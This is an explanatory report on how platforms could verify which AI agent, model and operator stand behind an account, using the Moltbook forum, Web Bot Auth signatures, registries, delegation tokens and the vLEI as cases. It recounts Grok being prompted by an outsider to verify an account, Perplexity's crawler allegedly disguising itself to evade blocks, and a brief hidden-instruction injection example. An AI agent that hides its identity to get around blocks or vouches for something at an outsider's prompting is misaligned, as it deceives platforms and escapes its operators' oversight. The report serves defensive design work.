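# Verifying which AI agent is behind an account

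## What a platform would have to verify

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, buying or calling other services. Agents now have their own accounts on online platforms, and whoever sets up such an account supplies the name, the profile and everything else on it. A platform that needs to know more has to find out which AI model makes the agent's decisions, and which operator (the person or organisation that deploys and runs the agent) is responsible for it. Engineers have proposed many kinds of evidence, including cryptographic signatures on each request, processors that report what software they are running, and statistical tests on a model's answers. These methods support different conclusions, partly because "this account is agent X" combines several claims.

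### The Moltbook case

On January 28, 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents could post and people could only read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that operators install on their own machines. Within days, the site reported 1.5 million registered agents, and screenshots of agents founding a religion or plotting against humanity had spread well beyond the site.

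To join, an operator pointed an agent at an instruction file on the site. The developer Simon Willison described how the agent then registered itself, read and posted through ordinary web requests, and returned at intervals of four hours or more to fetch new instructions. Registration produced an API key (a secret string the agent sends with each request) and a verification code. The owner claimed the agent by posting the code on X.

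That post tied an X account to a Moltbook account. It did not show who or what was writing the messages, and anyone who held the API key could send a message that the site would display as an agent's. Wiz, a cloud security firm that examined the site in its first days, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. In February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle, meant to keep humans out, when they submitted a post. 10a Labs (2026) noted in *When Agents Talk* that people could solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a model. The same study found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

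Even the ownership claim could mislead. Gizmodo reported that Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, got Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, to create and verify a Moltbook account. The verification followed Moltbook's rules, but an outsider had prompted it, and it could have happened without xAI's knowledge.

O'Reilly and Wiz separately found that a configuration error had left Moltbook's database open to anyone, without an account or password. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media broke the story on January 31 and confirmed for itself that agents' API keys were exposed. The database held 1.5 million API keys, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, and the keys were enough to post as any agent on the site, including the most popular. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last hole a little over three hours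 after Wiz made contact. For part of that time outsiders could no longer read the keys but could still rewrite existing posts, so the site's early record is poor evidence of which agent wrote what. Moltbook then stayed offline until February 3 and reset every agent's key.

The same database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents each, a ratio the press repeated widely. But *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher behind the findings, had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts are part of the 1.5 million, the rest come to about 29 per owner. O'Reilly reported in Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts, roughly one per owner, which leaves some 1.47 million unverified. The average of 88 therefore probably doesn't describe a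 typical operator. Registration took almost no effort, and Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that registering a million agents took minutes. The number of accounts was therefore useless as a guide to the number of parties behind them.

It is harder to tell how much of the content came from agents acting without a person's prompting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person's prompts will make those intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. Gaps of four, four and four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give more than 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous,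 and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classes as human-influenced. The outage offered a rough check, because every owner had to enter a new key by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing.

This evidence is suggestive, but it measures only an account's schedule. A person posting on a timer would be classified as autonomous, and an agent running on an unreliable laptop as human. Li also found no association between an account's timing and promotional language or other content markers of human involvement. Li interprets timing and content as separate dimensions of human influence. That is possible, but it leaves the outage as the main evidence for the classification.

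Moltbook is still running. Meta bought it in March 2026 and brought Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr into its Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. TechRound quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah writing internally about a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". DigitalToday reported that new terms in March made owners fully responsible for what their agents do, whereas the old terms had made the AI responsible for its posts. It also reported that an X account was still the only way to sign up. In June the site's counter showed 206,839 human-verified agents out of 2,895,874, about 7%, up from roughly 1% at the time of the breach. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents in data last revised in October. More agents now have an owner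 on record, but the record leads to a social media handle and contains nothing about the model.

### Five claims in one

A reader who took a Moltbook post to be the work of "agent X" was accepting at least five things:

1. Software, and not a person, chose the words or the action (the software claim).
2. The account holder has the same key as before (the continuity claim).
3. Operator O runs the agent (the operator claim).
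4. Model M produces its decisions (the model claim).
5. The agent's instructions and tools are the ones its operator declared (the configuration claim).

The claim that an account is run by software is imprecise. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told Huamani that Moltbook's content was a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a topic that a human had set. People also configure every agent at the start. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026), humans create the accounts, verify them and write the prompts. A platform that required agents to be free of all human direction would therefore have to reject every agent. The claim is more workable when it is about an individual act, such as whether a model chose a particular post or a person typed it.

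Moltbook checked only continuity at the moment of posting. Continuity is useful because a reputation can attach to a key even when nobody knows who holds it. But it depends on the holder keeping the key private, and in practice keys leak and organisations share them among several agents. The post on X gave some evidence for the operator claim, though an X handle may belong to a company, someone using a pseudonym or, in Grok's case, another AI.

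Moltbook had no evidence for the model claim, and the configuration claim was less reliable than most operators probably realised. OpenClaw agents take their character from files that a human writes. 10a Labs describes one, SOUL.md, that sets out beliefs and personality, and others that cover the posting routine and memory. Two agents on the same model can behave quite differently if their files differ. The routine that Willison quotes also had each agent fetch a page from moltbook.com every few hours and follow its instructions. An operator's truthful declaration of every instruction could therefore become false within hours if someone else edited that page.

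In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make similar distinctions for corporate security. They separate the identity of a model (its trained weights, the numbers that training produced), of an agent (a configured deployment, with its instructions and tools), of a workload (one running process on one machine) and of a delegation (what a person or organisation has authorised). The first two correspond to the model and configuration claims, and delegation comes close to the operator claim. They leave out the software claim because a company that issues identities to its own programs, unlike a public platform, already knows that they are programs. They also note that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so even proof of all five claims would not guarantee what an agent will do.

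### Who sees what

When an agent replies to a thread on a platform, the operator's software first fetches the thread. It sends the thread, the agent's instructions and a list of available tools to a model vendor, the company that hosts the model and keeps an account for the operator. The vendor runs the model and returns text, perhaps a request to post a certain comment. The operator's software reads that text and sends the comment to the platform using the agent's key.

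Most agents call a model that runs on someone else's computers, because the strongest models are available only through their vendors and few operators own hardware that could run a comparable one. Even OpenClaw, which runs on the operator's machine, usually calls a remote model. Some of the private messages that Wiz found on Moltbook contained agents' OpenAI API keys.

The platform deals only with the operator's software. It receives a comment, a key, a network address and a time of arrival. The model's vendor knows which model ran and whose account paid for it, but doesn't need to know where the text ended up and often can't find out. Only the operator sees the whole path, and it can change any step. For example, it can send the thread to a cheaper model, edit the answer, or ignore the answer and type something else. The platform can't tell these cases apart. If the operator runs an open-weight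 model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machine, there is no vendor to ask.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates, nonces and relays

Nearly every method of verification combines a few standard parts.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A model's weights are a file, so someone who downloads them can compare the copy's hash with the one the developer published. A platform that receives only the hash learns very little, because the operator may have copied it from a web page.

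A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key that the owner keeps and a public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. A forger would have to factor the first number in the public key. This is trivial for 33 but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, out of reach on existing computers for the numbers used in practice, which have 600 digits or more. In practice, the owner signs a fixed-length hash of the message, so a longer message doesn't require larger numbers.

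Moltbook's agents sent their secret API keys with each request and the site stored copies, which is why one open database exposed every account. If the site had stored public keys instead, a thief who read them could not have signed anything, though one who could also write to the database might have swapped in other keys. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not who signed it or whether a model wrote the text.

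A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. A chain of certificates lets a platform accept a key it has not seen before. Suppose the platform trusts authority R. R has signed a certificate for issuer I's key, I has signed one for Acme Ltd's key, and Acme signs a request with its matching private key. The platform checks all three signatures and concludes that the request came from Acme. It is relying on R to have chosen I sensibly and on I to have checked Acme's identity, since the signatures prove neither.

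A nonce is a fresh random number that the platform sends as a challenge. If the platform asks for a signature on 58213, an eavesdropper cannot replay yesterday's signature on 90774. Real nonces are long enough that they practically never repeat.

Nonces don't protect against a relay, in which someone passes the challenge to a genuine party and returns that party's answer as their own. A beginner playing correspondence chess against two grandmasters can hold out by copying each one's moves to the other. Likewise, an account that claims to run on model M can forward the platform's question to the real M and send back the answer. That answer is fresh, correct and from M, but it isn't evidence that M writes the account's other posts. A person who gave Moltbook's puzzle to a chatbot was also relaying the challenge.

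### Cooperative and dishonest operators

The value of these measures depends on whom the platform is guarding against. A cooperative operator wants the platform to know the truth and will register keys, install software and present credentials to help it do so. In that case the threat comes from outsiders: thieves, impersonators, and people like O'Reilly who get a genuine party to vouch for something it never considered. The owners of Moltbook's best-known agents faced this kind of threat when their keys leaked, and signatures would have helped them a good deal. If a cooperative operator signs a statement that its agent runs on model M, the platform mainly needs to check that the signature is real.

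The false claim comes from a dishonest operator. The operator holds its own keys legitimately, controls the machine and can rewrite the software, so its signature on a false statement is valid. The signature links the statement to the key's owner, which matters if the owner is a known company with something to lose, but very little if the operator is anonymous and can open another account in seconds. Moltbook had such operators. Li traced 32% of all comments in the data to four accounts that acted within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

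The distinction makes only a modest difference to the continuity claim, since either kind of operator can prove possession of a key, though a dishonest one may also lend the key to others. It matters far more for the model and configuration claims, because the facts are inside the operator's own systems. A platform that doesn't trust the operator needs evidence from a source the operator cannot alter: the vendor, the hardware, or the answers themselves. The software claim has the same problem, and it is worse there because a person and an agent can take turns on one account.

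An operator can also change categories. One who truthfully declares an expensive model in March can switch to a cheaper one in April, keep the same key and credentials, and still send requests that pass every check the platform made in March.

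## Signed requests and agent registries

An automated program usually identifies itself to a website in a line of text called the User-Agent, but it can write anything there. Some companies also publish the network addresses their programs use, but these lists are hard to interpret because a cloud provider's customers share and exchange addresses. A signature on each request is much harder to imitate. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing requests, called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421).

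An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is adapting the method to bots and AI agents. The group's main draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and Major works at Google.

### How an agent signs a request

Suppose that Acme Ltd runs an agent that comments on a forum. Acme generates a pair of keys and lists the public one in a file at a fixed address on its own website. This file is its key directory. The agent's software keeps the private key. Before each request, the software writes out the parts of the request that it is going to sign. In simplified form, the minimum looks like this:

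```
host:           forum.example
key directory:  https://acme.example
created:        12:00:00
expires:        12:01:00
key:            (a hash of Acme's public key)
tag:            web-bot-auth
```

The software signs this text and sends the signature with the request, in extra lines that also list the signed parts and give the directory's address.

The forum fetches the directory from Acme's website over an encrypted connection and looks for the key with the matching hash. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone changed a signed part on the way, because the texts then differ, or if the expiry time has passed. The forum can keep a copy of the directory, so most requests don't need a new fetch. If Acme's website is down and the forum has no copy, the right result is "unverified". Meunier and Major keep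 this separate from "invalid", because a failed fetch is no evidence against the sender.

Expiry limits the reuse of a signature but doesn't prevent it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Until the signature expires, anyone who has seen it can send it again. The minimal version ties the signature only to the forum's host name, so one that the agent made to read a thread would also be valid on a request to post a comment. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing signatures, so the risk comes mainly from servers along the route that decrypt the traffic.

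An agent can narrow what its signature is valid for by also signing the type of request, the exact page and a hash of the request's body (here, the comment). All of these are optional in the draft. Most automated requests only read pages, and a compulsory hash would force every agent to hold a whole message in memory before sending it. The optional parts are important for a platform where agents post or buy things. Such a platform can refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more, including a nonce, but it then has to remember which nonces it has accepted.

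### What a valid signature proves

The forum has now verified that someone with a key listed at acme.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that this does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

Continuity benefits the most of the five claims that make up "this account is agent X". The forum attaches Acme's reputation to the directory's address rather than to any one key, so Acme can replace its keys without losing that reputation.

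A signature's value as evidence of who operates an agent depends on what the forum already knows about the domain. A signature under openai.com is good evidence that OpenAI is responsible, since its ownership of that domain is well known and it has strong reason to guard it. A signature under a newly registered domain leads only to whoever registered it. The protocol is not designed to prevent an operator with a bad reputation from abandoning one address and setting up another. Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want platforms to recognise them.

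A signature provides no evidence about the model, because Acme's software signs the request after the text is ready, wherever the text came from. It also provides no evidence for or against the claims about software and configuration.

Sometimes the signature comes from a company other than the agent's operator. Many agents work through a remote browser, which another company runs on its own servers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined "signed agents", a category the company introduced in 2025, as agents that are directed by end users and whose signatures come from the infrastructure or remote browsing service they use. A website that checks such a signature learns the name of the browser company. The IETF draft allows two signatures on one request, so the agent can sign first and the browser can then sign over the agent's signature. Even then, the website learns only that the browser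 forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. Showing whether the agent's operator authorised the browser to act is a job for delegation tokens, which the draft leaves to other work.

### Status and adoption

The standard is late. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page set April 2026 as the date for sending the technical specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval. Meunier and Major's draft had not yet gone to the steering group in September, when the working group issued the current version. The charter also limits the work to sites that mainly serve people and excludes interfaces built for agents. Moltbook, where agents post through such an interface, would fall outside it, though such a site could technically use the same signatures.

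Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025 and adopted it without waiting for the standard. By July, according to Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025), a signature was one way for a bot to gain verified status on its network. Cloudflare has since merged its signed-agents category into the same programme. Its *Verified bots* requires operators to identify their bots or agents honestly and not to abuse their access, for example by ignoring a site's crawling rules. Operators can still use a published list of network addresses or a check on the address's registered name instead of a signature, so a verified agent doesn't necessarily sign its requests.

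To apply through BotBase, Cloudflare's directory of known bots, an operator declares who runs the bot, what it does and how it uses the content it reads. *BotBase for Operators* (Laxman, August 2026) reported that yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that Cloudflare had automated most of the review. Software now looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name is distinctive and tests whether its claimed identification method works, while staff see only the doubtful cases.

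These checks establish that the identification works, but not that the operator's description of the bot is true. Cloudflare can test the description against the bot's later behaviour, because it sees the same bot's traffic on millions of sites. It can remove a bot whose traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, and after repeated violations it can withdraw verified status from everything the organisation runs. A company that depends on web access therefore has a lot to lose. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) points out that a BotBase entry is only an assertion outside Cloudflare's network. The directory lists hundreds of bots, and its review doesn't cover the models behind them.

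Payment companies have a more immediate reason to identify agents, since a merchant who turns away a genuine shopping agent loses a sale. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025 to help merchants tell such agents from malicious bots. PPC Land reports that both this protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. Worldpay also helped create Visa's protocol, and Microsoft and Shopify were among the companies that gave feedback, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Akamai Collaborate to Solve Identity Challenges in Agentic Commerce*. That December, Visa (2025) announced that Akamai, a Cloudflare competitor, was also integrating the protocol.

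Agents now make real purchases. Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, an app that 10 million people in the US downloaded in 40 days (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). But in November Visa was still extending Agentic Ready, its preparation programme, to merchants and payment processors (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe*), which suggests that checking an agent's identity is not yet routine at the checkout.

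Payment companies have not settled on one scheme. In September, McConvey reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) that the three companies were trying to make their protocols work together. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published its own draft framework for comment. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will.

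### Registries and identifiers

A key directory belongs to one operator and contains little besides keys. Several other designs attach a description to the key or collect records on many agents, so that a platform can look up an unfamiliar agent. These designs differ mostly in who checks the records.

| Record | Who can create one | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key directory | Anyone with a web address | The platform checks that the address lists the key |
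| BotBase entry | Any Cloudflare customer | Cloudflare checks the means of identification and watches later behaviour |
| Signed A2A agent card | Anyone who runs an agent service | The reader checks the signature on the card |
| Decentralized identifier | Anyone | The reader checks control of a listed key |
| ERC-8004 entry | Anyone with an Ethereum account who pays the fee | The blockchain checks control of the account |
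| OpenID agent token (draft) | A customer of an identity provider | The provider checks a key, certificate or other secret |

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a draft format for describing agents that use Web Bot Auth. An operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests alongside its keys, and all of this information is self-reported.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol from Google that lets agents built by different companies call one another. Each agent publishes a card, a file with its name, skills and address, and can sign it. The signature shows that nobody without the key has altered the card. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. Because the card describes an agent as a service that others can call, a platform that an agent visits would still need some way to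 connect the visitor with the card.

A decentralized identifier, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a name that its owner creates without applying to any authority. The name leads to a document that lists the owner's public keys. Depending on the type of identifier, that document may be on an ordinary website or recorded on a blockchain. An agent can keep the same name when it moves between platforms, which helps with continuity, but its operator can create a thousand more names at almost no cost.

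ERC-8004 is a proposal for a public registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each entry is a token that points to a file describing the agent, and companion registries hold feedback from the agent's clients and the results of outside checks. Anyone can read the history, and no company can quietly delete it. However, the token is transferable, so someone who buys it also acquires the previous owner's good record and may run a different agent under it. A careful platform could notice the sale on the blockchain, but not what changed afterwards.

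*OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents*, an IETF draft by Sharif (2026), defines the fullest set of statements about an agent. OpenID Connect is the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons: an identity provider trusted by the website signs a short-lived token about the person signing in. Sharif extends this token to agents. The token must identify the agent and its owner, and the platform must confirm that the owner has an active account with the provider. The provider may add the agent's permitted actions, a spending limit, the result of a check against sanctions lists and a trust score from 0 to 100. In Sharif's example, a payment agent with a score of 72 is in the fourth of five trust levels and can carry out financial transactions up to its spending limit.

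Each provider chooses its own formula for these scores, so a 72 from one provider may mean something quite different from a 72 from another. The highest trust level requires hardware-bound keys, but the draft's list of verification methods doesn't include them, so a platform would have to take the provider's word. None of the ten statements in the draft names the model. An operator could add a model's name or hash to several of the records in the table, but that would be another declaration by the operator. Sharif's draft is an individual proposal that no IETF working group had adopted when it appeared in August 2026.

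As of April 2026, platforms had no standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to follow in deciding which agents to accept. Otsuka and colleagues, writing that month, found one NIST concept paper on the subject. NIST's cybersecurity centre had identified five areas to work on but had given no guidance on implementation. In February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

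### Copied, stolen and shared keys

A copied private key produces the same signatures as the original, so the platform cannot tell which copy made them. Signing keeps the key out of the platform's database, but the key is still on the operator's machines, and many operators are careless with secrets.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. The number of credentials may be part of the reason, since another analysis they cite found 144 non-human identities for every human one in companies' systems. The survey covered API keys, not signing keys, but a company that gives ten agents one API key could just as easily give them one signing key. Meunier and Major advise a separate key and a separate directory for each agent that an operator wants to distinguish. A platform can't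 enforce this, because ten agents sharing a key look like one busy agent.

A stolen key is harder to cancel under Web Bot Auth than it was on Moltbook, which had issued every key itself and could cancel them all at once. An operator that uses Web Bot Auth can only remove the key from its own directory, and each platform keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of that directory. The sample directory in the draft lets platforms keep a copy for one day. With that setting, a thief could keep signing requests for up to a day after the operator removed the key. The draft provides no faster way to cancel a key. Operators can tell platforms to refresh more often, but this adds traffic and causes more trouble whenever the directory is offline.

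If the operator lends the key, nobody tries to cancel it. Special hardware can prevent even the owner from copying the key, but the owner can still let someone else send requests through the machine. The platform receives a valid signature from the right key, so it has no reason to look further.

Some companies lend their identity to customers as a normal part of business. Cloudflare labels a bot an "intermediary" when one company runs the software and many different customers decide what it does. The requests all come under the company's name, and a website may trust the company without trusting every customer. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker proposed in July 2026 that intermediaries add a line to each request naming the party behind it. The website would then rely on the intermediary to report its customers truthfully, which is reasonable for a large company with a reputation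 but much less so for an unknown one. Lee and Becker also concede that the arrangement may work only for users who can risk being identifiable.

### Agents that avoid identification

The methods described so far work only if the operator wants the platform to recognise its agent, and some operators have good reason not to. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked user-directed agents and crawlers that collect training data from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network. Unless the site owner changes this setting, an agent that identifies itself is blocked, while one that passes for a person using an ordinary browser may get in.

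Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of something similar in August 2025. It alleged that when websites refused Perplexity's declared crawler, the company used another one that altered its User-Agent and changed network addresses. Cloudflare reported seeing this on tens of thousands of domains, with millions of requests a day. Perplexity disputed the account and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's browser traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling the web.

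None of the disputed requests carried a signature that could have identified their sender. Cloudflare had attributed them to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals, which outsiders could not easily check. It also had more direct evidence. After Cloudflare blocked the crawler, Perplexity's answers about the blocked sites became less specific, as one would expect if the traffic was serving Perplexity, whichever company's servers it came from.

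Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about a different claim, whether the customer or a piece of software is operating the account. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a Perplexity browser with an agent that can shop through a customer's own Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had refused to make it identify itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same permissions as the customer. Amazon knew whose account was being used in each case, but it could not tell from the login whether the customer or the agent was using it.

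Web Bot Auth can't identify agents that don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major warn that a platform can't infer from a missing signature whether the sender is automated, human or trying to evade detection, and the working group's charter rules out any attempt to pick out bots that don't take part. A platform meant only for agents can refuse every unsigned request, which gives honest operators a reason to sign. A shop or forum for people can't do the same, because its visitors' browsers don't sign their requests.

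## Tying an agent to the person or company that runs it

A valid signature links an agent to a web domain or a registry entry, but may not identify the person or company that runs it. The platform needs to know who that is to complain, send a bill or go to court. Before the agent does anything, the platform can require a credential issued after a check of the operator's identity. If the agent has no such credential, or is using someone else's, investigators can try to trace the agent to its operator afterwards through the vendor that hosts its model.

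### Delegation tokens

Suppose Dana asks an AI travel agent, built and run by Acme Ltd, to book her a hotel room. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to log in as Dana. The hotel then sees only Dana, which is the situation Amazon complained about in its dispute with Perplexity. If the agent makes a booking Dana didn't want, she can't easily show later that she didn't make it herself, and the hotel can't block the agent without also blocking her.

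A delegation token keeps the two apart. Dana signs in with an identity provider that the hotel trusts and agrees that the agent may act for her. The agent then sends the provider the token from Dana's login together with its own credential. The provider checks both and signs a new, short-lived token, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
issuer:     login.example
user:       dana
acting:     acme-travel-agent
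for use at: hotel.example
permitted:  book a room, up to €300
expires:    12:10
```

The hotel checks the provider's signature and the expiry time, and can record that Dana's agent made the booking on her behalf. Otsuka and colleagues found that existing standards work well for a single step like this, where one provider has authenticated both parties and the hotel already trusts that provider.

Agents often act long after the user has logged off. The provider can then send a request to the user's phone and issue the token once the user approves. This is practical for a hotel booking, but a person can't approve hundreds of requests an hour, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the method won't scale to autonomous agents.

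Only the identity provider has checked anyone's identity, and its checks vary widely. An employer's provider usually knows which employee has which account, while a consumer provider may know only an email address. Acme's link to the token is also indirect, since Acme registered the agent with the provider. Sharif's draft defines the agent's owner as the party responsible for what the agent does, but a definition in a technical draft doesn't make anyone legally liable. The draft's check that the owner's account is active doesn't help much either, since a fake company can have an active account.

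If the provider has registered Acme under a false name, the hotel and Dana are the first to lose money. They may be able to recover it from the provider under a contract or the general law, but the token gives them no such right.

### Chains of agents

Dana's agent might ask another company's booking agent to find the room, and the booking agent might use a third company's agent to pay for it. The hotel then receives a request from a payment agent it has never dealt with. It needs to know that the request originated with Dana and stays within what she allowed. The accepted principle is that each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. If Dana set a €300 limit, the payment agent's limit may be €250 but not €400.

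In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along such a chain check this. No widely deployed token format contains the whole chain in a form a stranger can verify, so the hotel has to trust that each company upstream kept honest records.

Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, and software can't confirm that one permission is narrower than another without a definition of each. Sharif recommends a naming pattern, as in "payments.transfer.initiate", but two providers could follow it and still give the same permission different names.

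The companies in the chain may also use identity providers that the hotel has no reason to trust. AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF, would bind each agent to its owner and leave an auditable trail back to a person. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it, its security section was still a placeholder. They report that the payments company Block uses the standards underlying AIMS in production, which is good evidence that the components work but much weaker evidence that companies with no prior relationship could verify one another's chains.

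Even a complete chain would record only what each party had permission to do. If hidden instructions on a web page lead Dana's agent to book the wrong hotel for €280, every token in the chain is still valid.

### The verifiable legal entity identifier

An identity provider can vouch for an account without knowing which company is behind it. National company numbers are unique only within one country, so they are of limited use to a platform with operators worldwide.

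The legal entity identifier (LEI) is the closest thing to a global company number. The G20 and the Financial Stability Board introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system, and accredited issuers assign the codes (Birch, 2026, *The Know-Your-Business Business*). Each code leads to a record of the company's legal name, address, registration and parent companies, which the company must renew every year.

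LEIs are public, so anyone can paste another company's LEI into an agent's profile. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed credential that prevents this. IETF's *AGTP-LEI* (2026), an individual proposal that no working group has endorsed, describes the chain of credentials. GLEIF is the root, qualified issuers sign credentials for companies, and further credentials cover people who hold particular roles in a company. The October version, by Hood (2026), also covers authorisation to deploy an agent, which starts the agent's chain of delegation. A platform that received such a credential could check the signatures from GLEIF down to the agent's key and learn which company sent the agent.

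The issuer establishes that the company exists and that the person requesting the credential may act for it. The company then vouches for the agent, and nobody outside the company checks that statement. The vLEI is therefore strong evidence for the operator claim if the company keeps control of its keys, but it is no evidence for the model claim. It also doesn't show that the company is honest or has any money, since a properly registered shell company is also a legal entity.

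If an issuer mistakenly gave an impostor a credential in a real company's name, that company would have to deal with the complaints, and platforms would bear losses until the issuer revoked the credential. The issuer could lose its accreditation over such a mistake, so it has more reason to be careful than the operator of a free registry.

Using the vLEI to tie agents to companies is still mostly a plan. In an August discussion paper, GLEIF (2026) explored how the vLEI could support payments by agents. GLEIF has also described Agent-Anchor, a prototype that binds a company's credential to an automated agent so that the other party can check it during a call or other interaction. A test with the Bank for International Settlements dealt with a more ordinary problem, the repeated identity checks that businesses face when they open accounts abroad. According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS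 test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*, GLEIF says the test showed that reusable credentials could reduce those checks.

The larger obstacle is that most companies have no LEI. Birch puts the number of LEIs at just over three million, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million companies, or about 200 for every LEI. Most holders have an LEI because a regulator requires it. Few small companies have one, and someone who runs an OpenClaw agent as a hobby isn't a company. If a site like Moltbook required a vLEI, it would turn away most of its operators. Individuals would need something else, such as a credential showing that a unique human is behind the agent.

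### Legal duties to name the operator

Platforms can require operators to identify themselves as a condition of having an account. An April 2026 review by Otsuka and colleagues covers the rules in the EU, the US, China, Japan and Singapore, and none of the measures it lists is a general legal duty on operators to give their names to the platforms their agents visit. Any of the five may have adopted one since.

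The most relevant EU rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which was due to take effect in August 2026. It requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI and marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. An agent can meet both requirements without revealing who runs it. The US had no federal law on AI identity.

China goes further in recording where AI output comes from. Its labelling rules require metadata that attributes content to the system that produced it, and providers of public-facing generative AI services must file those services with the regulator. These records identify the company that offers the AI service, which may not be the operator of an agent built on it. Under Singapore's cybersecurity guidance, organisations should keep a registry of trusted agents and authenticate them, but the guidance does not create a public register of operators. Japan's rules impose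 no binding obligations.

Writing for GLEIF, Kech (2026) argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the legal principles of responsibility are sound and that companies mainly lack a fast way to prove who sent an agent. Otsuka and colleagues think the law itself is incomplete, because no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. Kech is probably right about the simple case, in which a company sends its own agent to buy something and should answer for the purchase. The gap Otsuka and colleagues describe is more serious when an agent exceeds its mandate, or when several companies' agents contribute to a loss. In either case, a victim who can't find out who ran the agent has nobody to sue.

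### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

Courts can order a vendor to hand over a customer's details, but investigators first have to know which vendor to ask and roughly which session to ask about. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out, using the logs that model vendors keep for each customer's account.

Besides the agent, its operator and the vendor, the scheme involves a victim and an authority that investigates on the victim's behalf. Suppose an agent is running a romance scam on Rosa by text message. The authority has Rosa mention an invented reference code in her reply at 14:03. The agent passes her reply to its model, so the code ends up in the vendor's logs. The authority then asks each participating vendor to search sessions active within a minute or two of 14:03 for the code. A vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the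 account, or release the account's details under legal process.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted content a canary. A random code is easy to find and almost never appears by chance, but the operator's software can remove it by rewording messages before they reach the model. So they also use canaries that depend on meaning or style, such as an angry tone or a habit of asking two questions at once. Each of these is common, so the authority secretly picks several and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

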